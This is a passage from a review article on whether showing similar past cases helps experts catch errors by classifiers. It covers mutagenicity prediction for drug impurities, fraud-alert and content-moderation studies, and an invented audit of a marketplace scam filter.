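| Mutagens called positive | 3 | 5 |
| Non-mutagens called positive | 6 | 3 |
| Non-mutagens called negative | 2 | 6 |
| Mutagens called negative | 3 | 2 |
| Unresolved | 3 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 3/6 = 50% | 5/7 = 71% |
| Specificity | 2/8 = 25% | 6/9 = 67% |

Sensitivity here means the share of mutagens called positive, not the measure d′, and specificity means the share of non-mutagens called negative. Both exclude unresolved compounds. Derek gave an answer for all 17 compounds, and its results show that eight were mutagens and nine were not. When every compound is counted, the number of mutagens identified rose from three to five out of eight, and the number of non-mutagens correctly called negative rose from two to six out of nine.

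Review therefore helped with this set, but the combined models' predictions were unusually poor. They were right about 5 of the 17 compounds, while guessing by coin toss would get eight or nine right on average. The organizers had picked compounds that they expected to confuse the programs, so almost any sensible second opinion would have improved the results. Derek alone was right about 8, so the reviewers' 11 was a smaller improvement over Derek than over the combined models. Foster and colleagues also advise caution because the sample is so small.

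The table doesn't track individual compounds, so it can't show exactly how many of the combined models' nine wrong calls the reviewers detected. The reviewers must have changed at least three of the six false positives to negatives, because the other non-mutagens can't account for all six that ended up correctly classified. The table doesn't prove that they corrected any false negatives, because the two mutagens that the models had left unresolved could account for the whole rise from three to five correct calls.

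One of those unresolved mutagens was compound 19, which contains a group that appears nowhere in either program's data. The reviewers found no relevant test results for it elsewhere. They assigned class 3 because chemists use the compound to attach fluorine to other molecules, and a compound that reactive might also react with DNA. They reached this correct conclusion from chemical knowledge rather than from a supporting example, although they could tell from the lack of examples that the programs could not assess the compound.

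The cases described in the paper also make the arguments look more reliable than they are. The paper discusses four compounds in the table, and the reviewers were right about all of them. Overall, they were wrong about 5 of the 16 compounds they resolved.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of examples. The reviewers had Derek's notes on mechanisms, public test results for similar compounds and their own knowledge of chemistry, and nobody reviewed the same compounds with the examples hidden. All the paper's authors worked for Lhasa, which benefits if customers believe that its software makes expert review easier. An independent team might have chosen different cases or judged borderline ones less generously, though the affiliation doesn't make the chemistry wrong.

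### Surveys of drug companies

Industry surveys cover more compounds, but in them it is even harder to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the expert's own knowledge. Dobo, Greene and colleagues (2012) surveyed companies before M7 existed, in *In silico methods combined with expert knowledge rule out mutagenic potential of pharmaceutical impurities*. They found that once experts had interpreted the output, using several models was not significantly more accurate than using one. Perhaps a knowledgeable chemist already supplies most of what a second program would add. If so, the chemist might also recognize many dangerous chemical groups without seeing any examples.

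Sutter, Amberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge*, compared methods using two surveys from the US and Europe. The primary method, usually a rule-based program, had a negative predictive value (the share of negative calls that are correct) of at least 78% at every participating company. An additional expert assessment often raised this above 90%.

Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the compounds were mutagens. A later study by Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018), *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, examined 15,886 chemicals from companies' private collections, and 17% were mutagens. Someone who called all of these chemicals negative would have a negative predictive value of 83%. The 78% could therefore be no better than using no program, though the rise to 90% may still be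 valuable because it means fewer missed mutagens among the negative calls.

### How often FDA reviewers change a prediction

Amberg and colleagues report how often expert review changed the outcome for 519 impurities that the FDA analysed between May 2016 and April 2017. The reviewers agreed with the combined prediction in 87% of cases. They changed 4.2% of the positive predictions to negative and 2.1% of the negative ones to positive. Most of their influence was on indeterminate results, of which they called 61% negative and 11% positive and left 28% unresolved.

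A later FDA study covered 1,002 impurities. According to Lhasa Limited's summary, *Is expert review an essential step when assessing mutagenic potential of drug impurities?*, reviewers overturned 26% of all predictions, including 24% of the positive and 4.6% of the negative ones. Both studies used three programs. Reviewers may have become more willing to overturn positive predictions, but differences in the impurities or in how the studies combined the predictions could also explain the increase.

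These figures count changes, which aren't necessarily corrections. But we can use them to estimate a rough upper limit on error detection if we assume that the error rates for the company chemicals apply here. Among the company chemicals that both required models predicted to be negative, about 8% were mutagens. Among those that both predicted to be positive, about 40% were not mutagens, and that share was even higher when the models disagreed.

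| Combined prediction | Share that is wrong | Changed, first FDA study | Changed, later FDA study | Most errors that review could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | about 8% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 26% and 58% |
| Positive | at least 40% | 4.2% | 24% | 11% and 60% |

Even if every change was right, FDA reviewers would have caught at most about a quarter of the missed mutagens in the first study and somewhat over half in the later one. These limits assume that the impurities had the same error rates as the company chemicals, which may well be untrue. The FDA ran three programs instead of two, so the programs probably missed mutagens less often, and the reviewers may have caught a larger share of those missed. But the limits suggest that many errors remain after review, particularly where the programs agree and the examples give no reason for doubt.

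The reviewers' reasons are more informative than the totals. The later study identified nine reasons for overturning a prediction, and the two most common concerned the supporting examples. In one, the alert's chemical surroundings in the training molecules differed from those in the impurity. In the other, which was the argument for compound 4, the training molecules contained additional alerts that the impurity lacked. Regulators evidently use the examples to reject predictions as well as for reassurance. Measuring how often those reasons lead to the right answer requires test results for the impurities. The study made this check for 36 compounds, too few to judge the nine reasons separately.

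In both studies, reviewers changed a larger share of the positive predictions than of the negative ones. This is to be expected when a positive result from one program is enough to make the combined prediction positive. Changing a positive prediction to negative can save a company an unnecessary test or a costly purification step. But if the reviewer is wrong, patients may take a mutagen that nobody is controlling. Company reviewers have a commercial reason to prefer a negative conclusion, so it is useful that regulators repeat some of the analyses.

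### Standard arguments and reviewers' judgement

Because the same arguments recur, Lhasa has written 61 of them into its software, which suggests those that apply after a prediction. The software also marks training molecules whose alerts come from a group outside the fragment the prediction is based on, so a reviewer can quickly notice the problem that affected compound 4.

In *Assessing the utility of common arguments used in expert review*, Cayley, Foster and colleagues (2023) tested how often such arguments lead to the right conclusion, using data mainly from drug companies. They conclude that a fairly small number of arguments can accurately resolve many common situations. This is more direct evidence for the arguments than a handful of worked cases. But the analysis was automated, so it doesn't show whether a busy reviewer would apply the right argument. If a program can apply an argument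 reliably, its makers could also build it into the prediction, leaving the expert with the harder cases.

There is much less evidence on whether different reviewers reach the same conclusion. Mishima, Hashizume and colleagues (2018), in *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop*, write that the organizers called the 2016 workshop because scientists had not agreed on how to make these judgements. *Bridging science and curriculum* (2026), a paper on training toxicologists, still calls expert review "inherently subjective". Foster and colleagues accept that experts may classify the same compound differently. The exercise with 20 compounds could have measured agreement between reviewers, since several teams worked on the same molecules, but Foster and colleagues report only Lhasa's conclusions.

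Regulators try to stay consistent partly by looking up their earlier decisions. Kruhlak describes an internal FDA database of about 35,000 structures, where reviewers can find similar compounds with published test data and past analyses. An Ames result for a similar compound is independent evidence about the query molecule, unlike the agency's own earlier judgement that a similar compound was harmless. If that judgement was wrong, following it would repeat the error.

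### A chemists' tool from 2026

More than twenty programs can now predict Ames results, according to *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* (2025). Newer tools for predicting other properties often colour the molecule instead of listing similar ones. In *MolExplain* (Dhararag and Cashman, 2026), for example, a chemist draws a molecule on a web page and receives a prediction with a heatmap. Red areas count towards the predicted property and blue areas against it. The demonstration predicts whether ring-shaped peptides can pass through a cell membrane.

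Dhararag and Cashman did not test the tool with chemists. They work through one peptide and show that the heatmap highlights nitrogen atoms known to hinder passage through membranes. They list a comparison with expert review or laboratory tests as a next step. A single example with the expected answer shows that the colours can make chemical sense, but not whether anyone would notice a wrong prediction.

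The same peptide also illustrates a problem for error detection. The heatmap colours a methyl group deep blue, although chemists wouldn't expect that group to hinder the passage. The program describes each atom together with its surroundings and divides a fragment's score equally among its atoms, so the methyl group probably takes on the score of the nitrogen next to it. Dhararag and Cashman expect a trained chemist to recognise this but a less experienced user to be confused.

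The program also rescales the colours for every molecule, so a deep red or blue only means strong compared with the rest of that molecule. A prediction with hardly any evidence behind it can look as vivid as a well-supported one. The heatmap also shows no tested relatives, so a chemist can't use it to repeat the check that worked for compound 11, which showed that none of the examples contained the suspect group.

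## How far the findings apply to auditors of classifier decisions

An auditor of classifier decisions checks what a classifier has already decided. Fraud analysts do this with suspicious payments, content moderators with reported posts, and outside specialists with the safety filters of chatbots.

Auditors judge whether single flags or clearances are right, much as the birders and doctors judged single predictions. They also look for systematic faults, where the classifier goes wrong on a whole group of cases, such as posts written in dialect. Most of the evidence so far concerns single decisions. Three neighbours of one query can suggest a systematic fault, but auditors have to compare many cases to establish one.

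### Similar transactions next to a fraud alert

The study closest to an auditor's work comes from Rabobank, a large Dutch bank. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes a display that surrounds each alert with dots representing the $k$ most similar past transactions. The analyst chooses $k$. Dots that lie close together represent similar transactions, and each dot's colour shows whether the transaction turned out to be fraud.

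Weerts and colleagues compared four ways of measuring similarity, all versions of one formula:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j w_j\,(z_{aj}-z_{bj})^2}$$

| Distance measure | Numbers compared ($z$) | Weights ($w$) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | recorded facts, such as the amount | all equal |
| Feature contributions | how far each fact raised or lowered the model's score | all equal |
| Globally weighted values | recorded facts | each fact's average importance to the model |
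| Locally weighted values | recorded facts | each fact's importance to the model for this alert |

The contributions come from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a model's score among the features it used. Suppose the model's first rule tests whether the amount exceeds $10,000. Two payments of $9,990 and $10,010 that are otherwise identical have almost the same feature values, but the model may score them for quite different reasons. They would then be far apart when compared by feature contributions.

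To test the display, Weerts and colleagues simulated an analyst who looks only at the dots. This analyst's confidence that an alert is fraud is the share of fraudulent neighbours, with closer neighbours counting for more:

$$c=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j/d_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} 1/d_j}$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 if neighbour $j$ was fraud and 0 if it wasn't, and $d_j$ is its distance from the alert. With a fraud at distance 1 and legitimate payments at distances 2 and 4, the confidence is $1/(1+0.5+0.25)$, or 57%. An analyst who ignored the distances would estimate 33%.

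They then ranked the alerts once by this confidence and once by the model's own, and checked which ranking was better at putting true alerts ahead of false ones. They did this on the bank's fraud data and three public datasets, with $k$ from 1 to 500.

| Dataset | Simulated analyst compared with the model's confidence | Best measure for finding neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | mostly better, from about 20 neighbours | feature contributions |
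| Speech sounds | mostly better, from about 20 neighbours | feature contributions |
| Customers who leave a company | mostly better | feature values or locally weighted values |
| Incomes above $50,000 | worse on average, better only for a narrow range of $k$ | feature contributions |

The simulated analyst who ignored distances did worst on all four datasets. On two of them, about 20 neighbours were needed, so most of the experiments with people, which showed between two and six, may have shown too few. Only the heartbeat display, which showed 50, clearly exceeded 20.

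Feature contributions succeeded even though neighbours found through the model can share its mistakes. Those shared mistakes can be useful here. If the model has flagged many payments for the same reasons and most turned out to be honest, a new alert based on those reasons deserves suspicion. This works only if the colours come from investigations and not from the model.

However, the simulated analyst is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which the bank could build into the score without showing anyone the dots. It also had an advantage over the model because its stored cases included a test set that the model hadn't trained on.

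Four of the bank's fraud analysts then tried the display while thinking aloud. They rated its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 and its ease of use at 5.96. Nobody measured whether these or any other real analysts detected more errors with it.

### Experiments with working reviewers

No experiment published up to October 2026 appears to have shown past cases to professional fraud analysts, financial auditors, content moderators or reviewers of safety classifiers and measured how many of the model's wrong decisions they rejected. The experiments with these groups tested other kinds of help.

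A companion study, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), tested SHAP explanations on 159 people with basic knowledge of explainable AI. In the first of two experiments, 102 students judged alerts from the income data. They were right 59% of the time with the model's confidence alone and 61% with the explanation added, a difference that could be due to chance. Some students cited the true class of a similar case as evidence, although the study wasn't designed to test past cases.

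Two studies used the same three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed online purchases that the model had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) set the share of fraudulent purchases at half. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) kept the real share of 15% and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague.

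| Display | Accuracy, half fraud | Frauds caught, half fraud | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Frauds caught, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62% | 36% | 77% | 49% |
| Data and model score | 51% | 25% | 82% | 49% |
| Data, score and feature-based explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 81–83% | 38–41% |
| Data, score and random explanation | not tested | not tested | 83% | 39% |

The model's score lowered the analysts' accuracy in one study and raised it in the other. Accuracy is a weak measure at the real fraud rate, since someone who approved every purchase would be right about 85% of the time. The explanations slowed the analysts down, and random explanations did about as well as real ones. The ten-point fall in frauds caught could be due to chance, because there were only about 75 frauds per display. Even so, the analysts called themselves sure of up to 36% of their decisions with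 an explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone.

Amarasinghe and colleagues left example-based explanations to future work, but their interviews suggest that the analysts would welcome them. The analysts wanted to know whether the highlighted features fitted their team's past decisions, and how accurate such explanations had been on earlier purchases. Showing them similar labelled cases would provide much of this information.

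*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 25 professional content moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts without explanations, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the offending words. In each set, 10% of the posts broke no rule, so the moderators made about 2,000 judgements of wrong predictions per condition. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Accuracy didn't change detectably, even on the posts that broke no rule. The explanations came mostly from human annotations, so they were better than a real system's.

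That is about five times the 385 judgements needed to detect a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 60%. A platform could therefore run the missing experiment with its own moderators by showing them past cases instead of the tags.

Past cases helped people make moderation decisions in a study that did not use a classifier. In *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), 95 people from three Reddit communities and two groups of crowd workers judged comments. In one condition, participants saw each comment with 15 similar past comments and the decisions on them, marked the ones that set a precedent, and then gave their own answer. In the comparison condition, participants used written rules.

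In four of the five groups, participants' own answers were not reliably more accurate than those based on the rules. But when Chen and Zhang instead took the decision from the precedents participants had marked, accuracy in these groups was 16 to 23 points higher than with the rules. Participants evidently chose relevant cases well but used them poorly. An auditing tool could similarly have auditors mark which neighbours apply, then show what those neighbours imply. However, requiring people to follow past decisions also makes them repeat any mistakes in those decisions, and Chen and Zhang measured accuracy as agreement with earlier human judgements.

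Research on financial auditors has mostly studied their willingness to rely on AI. Earlier research cited in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) found that auditors discount contradictory evidence more when they think it comes from an AI system instead of a human specialist. Auditors may therefore reject too many correct predictions, unlike the birders, who accepted too many wrong ones. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, describes two further experiments that tested whether writing about one's professional strengths changes reliance on AI-supported advice.

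Some new audit tools do retrieve past material. The program in *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (2026) finds the accounting items that make a company look unusual and lists matching criticisms from past audit reports. An unusual figure for provisions, for example, brings up remarks about companies that hadn't set enough aside for bad debts. These remarks suggest what to check, but they don't show how often companies with that pattern turned out to be sound, because the list contains only criticisms.

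Evaluations of other tools are based on experts' opinions. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 professionals rated two explanation formats for trust, clarity and similar qualities. Experts who assessed the tool in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) reported more confidence and better documentation.

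Work on safety classifiers mostly tests the classifiers themselves. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured how well a model's confidence picks out its errors for human review. Setting aside the least confident decisions reduced errors for every model tested. Any display of examples should have to outperform this simple method. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), a program retrieves the five nearest moderation precedents for each message, but gives them to a model, not a human moderator.

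### Looking for systematic faults

The best test of examples for this task had a discouraging result. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a tag in the corner of the image. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. One display showed the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and a control display showed only predictions.

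None of the explanations helped people who didn't know what signal to look for. Even people who had been warned about possible signals didn't benefit from the training images. Adebayo and colleagues advise testing the model on inputs that contain the suspected signal. For example, if a hospital's tag makes a model diagnose arthritis, the examples shown for an X-ray without the tag may look normal.

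For auditors, groups of similar errors are more promising than examples shown with a single prediction. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) used two algorithms to group similar photographs on which an object detector had failed. Fifteen people looked at the groups and described where they thought the model did badly, such as "stop signs in snow". Johnson and colleagues then measured the model's accuracy on new photographs that fitted each description. People were right more often with the algorithms' groups than with a random set of errors.

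A description that fitted most of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same group differently. Even if every failure in a group shows snow, snow may not be causing the failures. An auditor also needs to see the snowy photographs on which the model succeeded, which the group leaves out.

### Conditions for carrying the findings over

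The earlier results apply to an auditor only as far as the auditor's situation resembles the experiments, and six conditions matter most.

The findings may apply differently depending on whether auditors can determine the right answer themselves. Moderators often can, because they have the policy and the whole post in front of them. In the Snapchat study, accuracy with the post alone ranged from 73% to 92%, measured against crowd workers' labels. Fraud analysts often can't, and those in Jesus's study caught barely a third of the frauds unaided. The decisive fact may be whether the cardholder made the purchase. Past cases can't reveal this, so the analyst may need to phone the cardholder. Even auditors who know the right answer may be misled by examples, since matching photographs led expert birders to give up right answers.

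The neighbours shown to an auditor may have unverified labels. Toxicologists have laboratory results, but a bank may have recorded a payment as legitimate only because nobody complained. In *FRAUDGUESS* (2025), a detection program flagged a card whose transactions had passed as legitimate, and investigators then confirmed that they were fraudulent. A display built before the card was flagged would have shown those transactions as legitimate neighbours. Weerts and colleagues recommend showing unverified cases in a separate colour.

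Labels written by language models are a growing problem in text moderation. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares such labels with human ones on 1.25 million online comments. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, flagged 65% of the comments that humans had labelled toxic and 19% of the rest. It flagged 22% of all comments, which implies that only about 8% were toxic by the human labels and that nearly four in five of its flags were wrong by the same standard. Supporting examples with labels like these would make many harmless comments look toxic.

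Auditors may not have time to compare cases. The Snapchat moderators spent about 18 seconds on a post, and if reading a neighbour takes five seconds, reading 20 would add 100 seconds. Payments are harder to compare, because the model in Jesus's study used 111 features. The Rabobank display avoids this problem by showing each payment as a dot, but the analyst then sees the neighbours' votes without their content. The analyst therefore can't use the method that worked best for doctors and chemists, which was to find a feature that separated the classes and look for it in the query.

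In most experiments, the researchers selected the examples and had no stake in the classifier, whereas a company under audit does have one. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analysed this problem mathematically for anchors, which are explanations that describe a set of inputs that all receive the same prediction. In the worst case, anchors gave an auditor no more information than the predictions did. The labels of examples also add nothing to the prediction when a company shows only neighbours from the predicted class, which it can truthfully call the most similar members of that class.

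The choice of test set can also make a model look better than it is. *SITO* (2026), an independent audit of a commercial text filter meant partly to protect children, reports that the vendor had evaluated a different version of the model, mostly on texts written under the same direction as its training data. The vendor had not measured how often the filter flags harmless text.

**Does anyone review unflagged cases?** At the merchant in the fraud studies, the system automatically approved 82% of purchases. The Rabobank analysts also saw only alerts. Reviewing only alerts can expose false flags but not missed fraud, however good the examples are. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes its system as a way to find the alerts most likely to be laundering, rather than to find most laundering. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, reviewing about 255 alerts a day takes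 12 to 14 full-time analysts, leaving nobody to review unflagged transactions.

A classifier's error rate can differ between flagged and unflagged cases. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, a new system for finding accounts used to move stolen money raised the yield of alerts from 61% to 89%. If the other alerts were false alarms, reviewers saw about 33 false alarms a month instead of 82, even though the total number of alerts rose. Reviewers who seldom see an error may accept the classifier's decisions more readily. The bird and heartbeat experiments can't show how much more readily, because a third to a half of the predictions in them were wrong.

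### An invented audit of a scam filter

Consider an online marketplace that uses a text classifier to flag scams in private messages. An outside auditor examines one day's 100,000 messages, of which 1% are scams. The classifier flags 80% of the scams and 2% of the honest messages. (The auditor doesn't know these figures at the start.)

| | Scams | Honest messages | Share of decisions that are wrong |
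|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,980 | 71% |
| Not flagged | 200 | 97,020 | 0.2% |

One flagged message reads, "My cousin can collect the bike on Friday and will pay cash." To support the flag, the company supplies three confirmed scams in which a cousin was also going to collect the goods. Because these examples come only from the predicted class, the auditor also asks for the most similar honest messages. Several of those also mention a relative collecting something. Unlike the honest messages, the three scams all ask the seller to pass on a code received by text message. The flagged message doesn't ask for a code, which gives the auditor a specific reason to doubt the flag.

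For each flag under review, the auditor should request the nearest verified cases from both classes, preferably ones the classifier didn't train on, along with each case's full text and the source of its label. The auditor should also run the search, or at least choose the distance measure and the pool of cases.

A separate search over all verified messages, without a quota for each class, makes the labels informative too. Suppose that most neighbours disagree with 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, the same rates as in the earlier theoretical example:

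| | Most neighbours honest | Most neighbours scams |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 1,188 | 792 |
| Right flags | 80 | 720 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 94% | 52% |

When one prediction in ten was wrong, agreeing neighbours lowered the chance of error to 4.7%. Here the same agreement leaves it at 52%, because so many flags are wrong to begin with. The auditor should therefore read flags whose neighbours agree as carefully as the others, and needs an estimate of the error rate to interpret the labels.

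The unflagged messages need a different approach. A random sample of 500 would contain about one missed scam. Even if it contained none, the true share of missed scams could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or about 580 a day. The auditor can do better by starting from confirmed scams and retrieving the unflagged messages closest to them.

Suppose this search returns half of the missed scams and 1% of the honest unflagged messages. The results would contain 100 scams among about 1,070 messages, so an auditor who read 500 of them would find about 47. The distance measure should not come from the classifier, which may have missed these scams because its own measure puts them close to honest messages. The auditor still needs the random sample, because the other 100 missed scams don't closely resemble any known scam.

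While reading the false flags, the auditor notices many foreign phone numbers and suspects a systematic fault. More false flags with foreign numbers would prove little, for the same reason that a group of snowy failures would. The auditor would learn more from two random samples of verified honest messages, one with foreign numbers and one without, chosen regardless of the classifier's decisions. If the classifier flagged 24 of 400 messages with a foreign number and 8 of 400 without one, the false-flag rates would be 6% and 2%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 7 percentage points.

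The phone number might still not be the cause, since people with foreign numbers may also write differently. To check, the auditor can resubmit the same honest messages with only the number changed and count how many decisions change.
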